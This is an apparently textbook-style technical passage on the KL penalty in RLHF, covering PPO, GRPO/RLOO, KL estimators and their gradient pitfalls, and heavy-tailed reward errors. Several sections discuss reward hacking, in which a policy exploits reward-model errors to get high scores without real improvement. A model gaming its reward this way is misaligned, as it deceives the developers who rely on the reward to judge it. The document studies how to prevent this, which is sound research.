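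The last of the four is the model's earlier skills. Fine-tuning on one kind of task can make a model worse at others, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. The reward usually covers only the training prompts, so even a perfect reward might not prevent this. The KL penalty is meant to help by keeping the policy close to the reference model, but it also applies only to the training prompts, so researchers have to test whether it protects behaviour on other prompts.

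### Why the direction matters

RLHF penalises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which researchers often call the *reverse* KL divergence. It averages over the policy's responses, whereas the *forward* KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over the reference model's. The difference matters most for responses that one model gives often and the other almost never gives.

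A policy that gives the exploit half the time and otherwise behaves like the reference model has a reverse KL divergence of about 2.8 and a forward one of about 0.69. If the exploit's reference probability were only one in a million, the reverse divergence would rise to about 6.2, while the forward one would stay at about 0.69. A forward penalty would barely reflect how unusual the new behaviour was, because the reference model's responses would almost never include it.

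The reverse divergence penalises a policy less than the forward divergence does for dropping responses. A policy that always gives the good answer has a reverse divergence of about 1.2, but its forward divergence is infinite because it never gives the dull answer. This suits a method meant to eliminate bad responses, but it also means the penalty does less to preserve variety than to discourage text that the reference model would rarely produce. If a policy drops responses that make up half of the reference model's probability and keeps the others in proportion, its reverse divergence is only $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

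The derivation of $\pi^*$ also relies on the reverse divergence, because it needs the reward and the penalty to be averages over the same responses. The forward divergence would lead to a different solution. In addition, on-policy training can estimate the reverse divergence from the responses it already samples from the policy.

### Penalties, budgets and early stopping

A KL penalty discourages drift from the reference model but doesn't fix the amount. The amount depends on both $\beta$ and the reward model's scale, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.8 raises the KL divergence from about 1.0 to 2.9 and reduces the expected true reward from about zero to −0.72. Increasing all the reward model's scores by 25% at $\beta = 1$ would have the same effect. A value of $\beta$ that worked for one reward model therefore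 may not work for another.

Instead of fixing $\beta$, the developer can set a KL budget and look for the highest reward achievable with a KL divergence of at most $K$. For a single prompt, the solution has the same form as before, with $\beta$ chosen so that the KL divergence equals $K$. In the example, a budget of 1.04 leads to the same policy as $\beta = 1$. Rescaling the rewards changes the corresponding $\beta$ but not the policy, so a budget is easier to reuse with a different reward model. A budget is no better at separating exploits from real improvements, because the policy can use all of the allowed divergence on an exploit. Lambert notes that some reinforcement learning runs adjust the strength of the penalty during training. When the adjustment targets a chosen KL divergence, the penalty acts much like a budget.

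With early stopping, the developer halts training when the policy reaches a chosen KL divergence, or when human ratings or another independent measure start to fall. This leaves the objective and its optimum unchanged. The final policy then depends on the path the training algorithm took, and it may have drifted in ways that earned no reward. With a KL penalty, training can in principle continue until the policy converges.

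This difference may matter less in practice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training at a KL threshold. Its main evidence is one set of penalty experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which is not enough to assume that the two methods are interchangeable for every reward model and algorithm.

### Does the penalty preserve earlier skills?

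Low KL divergence seems to go with less forgetting, but the penalty itself may contribute little to this effect. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, comparing supervised fine-tuning with GRPO. GRPO is a relative of PPO that scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt. Its reward here depended only on whether the response succeeded. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, coding and instruction following.

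As the models improved at the new task, their scores on the unrelated benchmarks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in those scores. Larger supervised models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off on science questions.

Models forgot more when their forward KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, was larger. A curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. It explained 96% in a small image-classification experiment, which Shenfeld and colleagues could repeat many more times. In that experiment, the reverse divergence, which RLHF penalises, explained 93%, and measures of how much the network's weights had changed explained at most 58%.

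The image experiment also tested this more directly. The network had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and any digit of the same parity counted as correct. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would require the least drift and used them for supervised training. The resulting network forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that the final distribution matters more than the type of algorithm.

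None of the language-model runs used a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the small drift to on-policy training, in which the model learns from responses it was already fairly likely to write. On the science task, a simpler on-policy method that learned only from correct responses behaved like GRPO. SimPO, an offline relative of DPO that uses both correct and incorrect responses, behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

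Under assumptions that neural networks don't generally meet, reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 provably converges to the successful policy closest to its starting point. If the policy can represent any distribution, it keeps the correct responses in their original proportions. The formula for $\pi^*$ gives the same result as $\beta$ approaches zero, because all correct responses tie for the highest reward. A learned reward rarely produces such ties, so it offers much less protection against collapse.

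In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested how the KL penalty affects forgetting. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned the general-knowledge task, supervised fine-tuning raised its accuracy by 11.1 percentage points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO raised its accuracy by 14.6 points without lowering that average. The balance between learning and forgetting was similar whether they ran GRPO with the penalty ($\beta = 0.05$) or without it ($\beta = 0$), except in Llama models trained to follow instructions.

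Chen and colleagues agree with Shenfeld and colleagues that on-policy data is the main reason reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. But in Chen and colleagues' experiments, drift from the initial model did not always predict forgetting, so the relationship may not hold generally. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the model generated new training responses at the start of each pass through the prompts.

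Two other experiments also suggest that the KL penalty does little to preserve old skills. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), removing the penalty from GRPO did not reduce final average accuracy across a sequence of tasks, though training became unstable later in the sequence. The penalty may therefore help to keep a long run stable. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) adds a reverse KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on financial and science questions, with coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1. Weak penalties left forgetting almost unchanged, and stronger ones could reduce learning of the new task without restoring the old skills.

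These results weaken part of Korbak and colleagues' 2022 argument that RLHF owes its success to the KL term. They based it partly on the fact that reinforcement learning without the term led to degenerate text. On-policy training with rewards for correct answers can evidently work well without a KL term, but on-policy training may not protect a model when the reward is learned. InstructGPT did worse on standard benchmarks despite on-policy training and a KL penalty.

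## PPO: training on the model's own responses

PPO approaches the best policy under the KL penalty through many rounds of small updates. In each round, the current policy generates a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that led to better results than expected and lowers the probability of tokens that led to worse results. The next round starts with new responses from the updated policy.

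In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games, where an action might be the movement of a joint. In a language model, each action is the policy's choice of the next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 on two million of its own responses in batches of 512 or 1,024, which comes to between 2,000 and 3,900 rounds. In each round they took four gradient steps, each a small change to all of the policy's parameters in the direction that most improves the objective.

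### A reward for every token

PPO implementations for language models usually charge the KL penalty token by token, as InstructGPT's did, and add the reward model's score at the last token, $T$:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the response.

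Suppose a prompt asks whether it is safe to eat raw chicken and the policy answers "Cook it first". The response has four tokens, because the policy also has to produce a marker that ends it. Let the reward model's score be 1 and $\beta$ be 0.1:

| Token | Policy's probability | Reference probability | Log-ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | −0.069 |
| it | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
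| first | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.288 | 0.029 |
| End marker | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.470 | 0.953 |

The rewards add up to 0.91, which is the score of 1 minus 0.1 times the total log-ratio of 0.875. The penalty lowers the reward for "Cook" because the policy is now twice as likely as the reference model to choose that word. It slightly raises the reward for "first", which the policy has become less likely to write. The log-ratio of a single token or response can be negative, even though the KL divergence, which is an average over many responses, can't be.

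### Advantages and the critic

The simplest way to learn from these rewards is the policy gradient, which changes the parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} A_t \,\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the gradient, and $\nabla \log \pi$ is the direction that makes a token more likely. The *advantage* $A_t$ estimates how much better the outcome was than the expected outcome before the policy sampled that token. A positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it.

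Training could use the total reward instead of the advantage, but learning would be much noisier. Every token in the chicken answer would become more likely because its total reward, 0.91, is positive, even if the policy usually earned 2 on that prompt. Over enough samples, the policy would still come to favor better responses because higher rewards produce larger increases in probability, but this could take a very long time.

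PPO therefore trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the reward still to come at each point in a response. Let $V_t$ be its prediction just before token $t$, with a value of zero after the end. The surprise at each token is the reward received plus the change in the prediction:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

The advantage combines this with the surprises that follow:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

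Schulman and colleagues' formula also discounts later rewards, but Ziegler and colleagues set the discount factor to 1, which removes it. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and some invented predictions from the critic, the example gives:

| Token | Critic's prediction before it | Surprise $\delta_t$ | Advantage $A_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| it | 1.00 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| first | 1.10 | −0.17 | −0.12 |
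| End marker | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

"Cook" gets most of the credit because the critic's prediction doubled after the policy wrote it. The prediction fell after "first", perhaps because an answer that gave a cooking temperature would have scored higher. PPO will make "Cook" more likely and "first" somewhat less likely, even though the response containing both scored higher than the critic initially predicted.

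The parameter $\lambda$ determines how much the advantages depend on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$, each advantage is the surprise at that token, so a bad prediction leads directly to a bad update. At $\lambda = 1$, each advantage is the sum of all the rewards that followed, minus the critic's prediction at that point. This is less sensitive to the critic's errors but includes all the randomness in the rest of the response.

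The critic learns alongside the policy by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and a target. One simple target is the reward that followed, so in the example the critic's prediction of 0.50 for the prompt would move towards 0.91.

### The clipped update

Generating text is slow, so taking several policy-gradient steps on each batch of responses, rather than discarding it after one, saves time. But Schulman and colleagues found that doing this with the plain policy gradient often led to "destructively large policy updates". After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that generated the responses, and nothing in the formula stops later steps from changing the same tokens' probabilities further and further.

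PPO compares each token's new probability with its probability when the policy wrote the response:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

It then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\right]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of the range. Schulman and colleagues suggest $\epsilon = 0.2$, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2.

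In the example, "Cook" has an advantage of 0.42 and a starting probability of 0.40. The objective improves as its probability rises to 0.48, where the ratio reaches 1.2, and then stays flat. For "first", which has a negative advantage, the objective improves as the probability falls from 0.30 to 0.24 and then stays flat.

Taking the minimum of the two terms matters when a token's probability has moved the wrong way. Suppose training on other responses raised the probability of "first" to 0.39, a ratio of 1.3. The unclipped term is now the smaller one, so the gradient still lowers the probability. Clipping removes the gradient only when the probability has moved too far in the right direction.

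At the first gradient step on a batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect until the second step. Clipping also doesn't guarantee that ratios stay within the range, because all tokens share the same network and a step that raises one token's probability can push another token's ratio past its limit. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region, a zone around the old policy that the update must stay within.

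Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Without any limit, the average score was −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the averages were 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70. These results support having some limit, but they are a poor guide to the right $\epsilon$ for a language model because the networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units each.

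### Clipping and the KL penalty limit different things

Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but they compare it with different models. Clipping uses the version of the policy that generated the current batch, so the point of comparison changes with every batch. The reference model used in the KL penalty normally stays the same throughout training.

If "Cook" keeps earning a positive advantage and its probability rises by the full 20% in every round, it goes from 0.40 to 0.48, 0.58, 0.69, 0.83 and then almost 1. All five updates stay within the clipping range. Meanwhile, the word's log-ratio against the reference model grows from 0.69 to 1.60, and the penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ grows from 0.07 to 0.16. Only the KL penalty reflects how far the policy has moved in total, and it will stop the rise only if it exceeds the reward for writing "Cook".

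Schulman and colleagues also tried a KL penalty in place of clipping in the original PPO paper, which adds to the confusion. Like clipping, this penalty compared the new policy with the previous one. They doubled or halved its coefficient when an update moved the policy much more or much less than intended. Its best average score on the robotics tasks was 0.74, compared with 0.82 for clipping. RLHF systems that use clipping can still need a separate penalty against the reference model.

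*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives another reason large runs can drift from the sampling policy. The fast software used to generate text may assign slightly different probabilities from the software used for training, in which case the ratios are not exactly 1 even before the first update. DeepSeek drops a response from the update if its advantage is negative and the policy has moved too far from the probabilities recorded when the response was sampled. The company found that this stabilised some otherwise unstable runs.

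### Estimating the KL divergence from samples

An exact KL divergence would require a sum over every possible response, so training code estimates it from the responses it has. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators in a blog post that many later implementations follow. For a sample from the policy, let $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ be the reference probability divided by the policy's. The estimators are

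$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

The first is the log-ratio from the definition of the KL divergence. It is *unbiased*, meaning its average is exactly right, but individual values are often negative and vary widely. The second is never negative and varies less, but its average is slightly wrong. The third is $k_1$ with $u - 1$ added. The average of $u$ over the policy's samples is 1, because multiplying $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ by $\pi$ and adding up gives the sum of the reference probabilities, which is 1. Adding $u - 1$ therefore leaves the average unchanged. It also cancels much of the noise, and the result is never negative because $\log u$ is never greater than $u - 1$.

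Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions with known KL divergences. The spread in this table is the standard deviation of a single sample's estimate, as a multiple of the true value:

| Estimator | Bias at KL 0.005 | Spread at KL 0.005 | Bias at KL 0.5 | Spread at KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| $k_2$ | 0.2% | 1.42 | 25% | 1.73 |
| $k_3$ | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

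When the two distributions are close, $k_3$ needs far fewer samples than $k_1$. At a KL divergence of 0.005, reducing the estimate's spread to 10% of the true value would take 40,000 independent samples with $k_1$ and about 200 with $k_3$. At a divergence of 0.5, most of this advantage is gone.

For the chicken answer, the token estimates add up to 0.88 with $k_1$, 0.39 with $k_2$ and 0.33 with $k_3$. $k_1$ and $k_3$ would agree on average over many responses, but they can differ this much on a single response.

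Developers can remove more of the noise by computing the exact KL divergence at each position, summing over all possible next tokens. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) lists this option alongside Schulman's three estimators. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* uses Rao-Blackwellisation, a technique that replaces part of a random estimate with an exact average.

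### Putting the KL term in the loss

Schulman's tests measured how well each formula estimates the value of the KL divergence. But training uses its gradient, and a formula that estimates the value well can still give a bad gradient.

In the procedure described so far, the KL term is part of the reward. The code treats it as a fixed number, and the policy gradient makes responses with a high penalty less likely. A developer can instead add the estimator to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and have the software differentiate it directly. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, InstructGPT used $k_1$, and DeepSeekMath, the 2024 model that introduced GRPO, used $k_3$. *SeRL* (2025) reports that GRPO puts $k_3$ in the loss, while RLOO, another method without a critic, puts $k_1$ in the reward.

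Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that differentiating the estimator usually gives the wrong result. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own samples. When the policy changes, the numbers in the average change, and so does how often each of them occurs. For an unbiased estimator $\hat{k}$, the full gradient therefore has two parts:

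$$\nabla \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \hat{k}\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{k}\,\nabla \log \pi\big]$$

The loss supplies only the first part, and the reward supplies only the second.

The earlier example with two responses shows the effect. The reference model gives A and B 50% each, and the policy gives them 90% and 10%. If one parameter, the log-odds of A, controls the policy, the correct gradient of the KL divergence is 0.20. It is positive because making A even more likely would increase the divergence. The estimators give:

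| Estimator | Average gradient when in the reward | Average gradient when in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.20 | 0 |
| $k_2$ | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| $k_3$ | −0.20 | 0.40 |

Putting $k_1$ in the loss adds noise to training without providing any penalty. The gradient of $k_1$ is $\nabla \log \pi$, which is 0.1 for A and −0.9 for B. These average to zero when A has a probability of 90% and B has 10%. The average is zero for any policy because probabilities add up to 1.

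The second estimator has a biased value but the correct gradient. With $k_3$ in the loss, the gradient is that of the *forward* KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, instead of the reverse one that RLHF is supposed to penalise. It still pulls the policy towards the reference model, but a run that balances it against a reward will end at a different policy. Tang and Munos give a formula for that policy:

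$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{c - r(x,y)}$$

where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The forward divergence does little to discourage responses that the reference model hardly ever gives. In the earlier example with a dull answer, a good answer and an exploit, the intended penalty at $\beta = 1$ left the exploit with a probability of 21%. With the formula for $k_3$ in the loss, that probability rises to 82% and the expected true reward falls from about zero to −1.6. This calculation treats each response as a single choice and assumes that training reaches the optimum, which a real run might not do.

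In text, each token affects the ones that follow, so choosing "Cook" also affects how much the policy drifts later in the response. A loss computed separately at each token omits this effect, so it gives at best part of the gradient for the whole response. In the chicken answer, "Cook" alone has a log-ratio of 0.693, but the log-ratios from "Cook" to the end add up to 0.875. A penalty in the reward accounts for the later drift, because each token's advantage includes later rewards.

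### How much the wrong gradient matters

Tang and Munos listed places where the problem might occur, including two open-source training libraries, TRL and Open Instruct, and the published pseudocode for GRPO. They tested its effect by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with a small coefficient of 0.001. Using $k_3$ in the loss led to nearly the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence as using the correct gradient. They suggest that this is because the policy stayed near the reference model, where the forward and reverse divergences are almost equal.

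The difference was large when the two models were far apart. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them. The correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence steadily, while using $k_3$ in the loss made little progress. Gradients that also accounted for later tokens did better than both. In long reinforcement learning runs, the model may drift far enough from the reference model for the choice of gradient to matter, but Tang and Munos left that for later work.

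Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared the options over a wider range of coefficients. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, using $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1. With $k_1$ in the loss, training was often unstable. With $k_3$ in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at every value of $\beta$, which Shah and colleagues attribute to high bias and variance. The bias can be large enough to reverse the sign of the gradient, as in the two-response example, where the penalty would push the policy further from the reference model.

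Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss, but $k_1$ in the reward gave better models. At $\beta = 0.05$, its relative advantage for the Qwen model averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions that were not part of training. For the Llama model, the advantage averaged 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

These gains may not all come from having the right gradient. Smaller values of $\beta$ also gave better results, so the penalty held performance back in these experiments. As the table of gradients shows, the same $\beta$ can produce a stronger or weaker pull depending on the estimator, and a weaker pull would have looked like an improvement. The rewards came from checking the final answer, so the experiments don't show which option protects better against exploiting a learned reward.

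Shah and colleagues did find that the penalty helped in asynchronous training, where some machines generate responses while others update the policy, so the responses come from a policy that is several updates old. Runs with no penalty became unstable, and adding either $k_1$ to the reward or $k_3$ to the loss stabilised them.

DeepSeek has adopted a correction. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes multiplying $k_3$ by the ratio $\rho_t$ from the clipped objective before putting it in the loss:

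$$\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\,\big(u_t - 1 - \log u_t\big)$$

This adjusts for the fact that the tokens came from the old policy. It also fixes the gradient, even at the first step when the ratio is 1, because the software now differentiates the ratio too, which supplies the missing second part. In the two-response example, that part contributes −0.20, which brings the 0.40 down to the correct 0.20. Shah and colleagues note that the correction gives the gradient of the KL divergence at each token but still omits the effect on later tokens.

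DeepSeek's main concern was instability. Without the correction, the gradient of $k_3$ weights each token by $u$, which has no upper limit. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.001, the token gets a weight of 500, while the correct gradient weights it by the log-ratio, about −6.

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses $k_2$ to deal with the same problem in diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. Its estimate applies to whole responses, where the exponential in $k_3$ can become very large. If the policy's log-probability for a response is 10 below the reference model's, $k_3$ is about 22,000 and $k_2$ is 50. The paper cites Tang and Munos for the fact that $k_2$ has the correct gradient.

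### Setting β

Many developers keep $\beta$ fixed and choose it by comparing a few values. The right value depends on the scale of the rewards, so Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's responses. Even so, runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences, which made the runs hard to compare.

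For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL divergence and adjusted $\beta$ during training:

$$e = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{\text{new}} = \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e)$$

One of their experiments had a target KL divergence of 8. If the measured divergence is 8.8, the error $e$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ rises by 1%. If it is 12, the error is clipped from 0.5 to 0.2 and $\beta$ rises by 2%, the largest increase possible in one adjustment. Even at that rate, doubling $\beta$ takes about 35 adjustments. The slow response keeps one noisy measurement from disrupting training, but it also means that the policy can overshoot the target before $\beta$ has risen enough to prevent it.

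*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) gives an example of this. In a PPO run with an adaptive KL coefficient that started at 0.05, the reward rose at first and then began to fall midway. The paper attributes the fall to the policy moving so far from the original model that the KL term came to dominate the objective. PPO without KL control reached a higher reward, but with a much higher KL divergence. The scores came from the same reward model that the policies trained on, so they can't show which policy was actually better.

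Because of such cases, developers need to track the reward model's score and the KL divergence separately. Their weighted sum can fall because the responses got worse or because the controller raised $\beta$, and the two causes require different fixes. Reading some of the responses also helps. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) describes PPO runs with an initial $\beta$ between 0.2 and 0.4. The experimenters discarded any run that finished with a KL divergence above 20. In their experience, larger KL divergences went with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

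A threshold like this doesn't carry over well to other tasks, because the KL divergence of a response is a sum over its tokens. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 8 applied to continuations of 24 tokens, or about 0.33 per token. The same target would allow only 0.016 per token in a 500-token answer. Some implementations average the KL divergence over tokens instead of summing it, so a published coefficient is only useful if the paper also explains how its code measures KL divergence.

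The measurement itself can be wrong. The documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, from PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, warns that $k_3$ is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the policy being measured. On other tokens it still gives a plausible positive number, but that number doesn't estimate the KL divergence in either direction. This can easily happen when a developer logs the value after several updates on the same batch.

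### RLOO and GRPO: training without a critic

The critic in PPO is usually another large network, and its predictions may be poor, especially early in training. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) replace the critic with a comparison between several responses to the same prompt.

RLOO computes each response's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other responses from its own reward. Suppose four responses score 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2. The last three average 0.2, so the first response's advantage is 0.8. The remaining advantages are 0.27, −0.27 and −0.8. Because each baseline excludes the response's own reward, it doesn't depend on that response, which keeps the gradient unbiased. RLOO stands for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, since it adds this baseline to REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method.

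GRPO subtracts the average reward of the whole group, including the response itself. The average here is 0.4, so the advantages are 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6. These are three quarters of the RLOO values, and with a fixed group size this factor is constant and only changes the size of the step. GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping and normally puts the KL penalty in the loss.

In its original form, GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example this gives 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. But four responses whose scores were 40 times closer together would get the same advantages. Differences that small may just be error in the reward model, and the division gives them as much influence as real differences in quality. The division also weakens the KL penalty where the scores are closest, because it scales up those rewards the most. *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives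 a version that subtracts the average without dividing.

Without a critic, both methods give every token in a response the same advantage when the rewards are of the kind described here. In the chicken answer, PPO raised the probability of "Cook" and lowered that of "first", whereas GRPO would raise both or lower both, depending on how the whole answer compared with its group. The GRPO objective in *DeepSeek-V3.2* also averages over the tokens of each response, so each token in a bad 1,000-token answer has a tenth of the weight it would have in an equally bad 100-token answer.

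A group also provides no reward signal if every response in it gets the same score. This is rare with a learned reward model but common with verifiable rewards. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, about 59% of groups of five will be entirely correct. PPO's critic can still provide a signal in such cases because its predictions change from token to token, but that signal is only as accurate as the predictions.

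Without a critic, the policy can still learn which tokens help, because they appear more often in better responses. But each response provides only one comparison for all its tokens, so longer responses require more samples to separate the tokens that mattered from those that happened to be there.

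## Where the KL penalty fails, and what can replace it

The KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the reward model's errors are small. But a small KL divergence doesn't always limit what a policy can gain from those errors, and a penalty strong enough to prevent exploits may also prevent real improvements. Researchers have tried measuring the policy's drift from the reference model in other ways, moving the reference model, changing the policy updates and making the reward harder to exploit. Most of their experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

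### Rare responses with enormous scores

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that some kinds of error defeat the penalty completely. They treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask how quickly large errors become rare among the reference model's responses. If errors are *light-tailed*, as in a normal distribution, the chance of an error above $t$ shrinks at an exponential rate or faster. If they are *heavy-tailed*, it shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

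$$\lim_{t \to \infty} e^{at}\,\Pr(\text{error} > t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0$$

A simple case shows why this matters. Suppose ordinary responses score 0 and one exploit scores $t$. The policy behaves like the reference model, except that it gives the exploit with probability $10/t$. Its average score is then 10, whatever $t$ is. The KL divergence depends on how rare the exploit was to begin with:

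| Exploit's score $t$ | Policy's probability | KL divergence if the reference probability is $1/t^3$ | KL divergence if it is $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

The KL divergence is roughly the exploit's probability times its log-ratio. In the heavy-tailed column, a tenfold increase in the score lets the policy use the exploit a tenth as often, while the log-ratio grows only slightly. The policy can therefore keep its average score of 10 with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. In the light-tailed column, the log-ratio grows about as fast as the score, so the KL divergence stays close to 10.

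If the exploit is no better than an ordinary response, the true reward hasn't changed. Raising $\beta$ doesn't help, because $\beta$ multiplies the KL divergence, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. The formula for the best policy $\pi^*$ is also undefined, because the sum $Z(x)$ is infinite at every $\beta$.

The true reward does improve when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. The best policy multiplies a response's probability by two factors, the exponential of its true reward over $\beta$ and the exponential of its error over $\beta$. With independence, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of true reward. If both quantities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the best policy at $\beta = 0.5$ has an average true reward of 2 and an average error of 2. Half the KL divergence comes from favouring responses with higher errors, but lowering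 $\beta$ further still raises the average true reward.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They describe normally distributed errors that average zero at every level of quality but occur only in responses of middling quality. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling responses, so even the strongest selection for high scores can't produce an excellent one.

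A maximum reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, for example, a KL divergence of 0.02 can't raise the average reward by more than 0.1. Developers can impose a maximum by clipping the reward, but clipping distorts the reward when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would learn to ignore very large losses.

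Training might also never find such a policy. PPO can reinforce only responses that it samples, and the reference model in the second row of the table gives the exploit about once in a billion responses. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that these low-KL policies are only one family of policies that score highly.

### The tails of real reward models

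To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters (based on Pythia) and one with 7 billion (Starling). Each scored 30,000 strings of random tokens. The larger model also scored 16,000 short texts by Llama 2 7B Chat, which are more like the responses a policy would write. The smaller model's scores for random strings and the larger model's scores for the Llama texts were roughly normally distributed. The distribution of the larger model's scores for random strings was ambiguous.

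Sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so they also used an automated search for token sequences that the 7-billion-parameter model would score highly. The highest-scoring sequence it found was extremely unlikely under Llama. A policy that used it 1% of the time would raise its average score by only 0.026 but have a KL divergence of 13.35, about the same as choosing the best of 1.7 million responses.

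This is some evidence that reward models have light-tailed errors, though the experiment measured scores, not errors. A sample of 30,000 gives little information about responses that occur once in a billion, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

If the tails are light, heavy-tailed errors can't explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that it happens because error and quality are dependent, since the features that produce large errors may also make a response worse. The theorem is therefore more useful for anticipating problems with new kinds of reward than for explaining past failures.

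### Good changes that the penalty prevents

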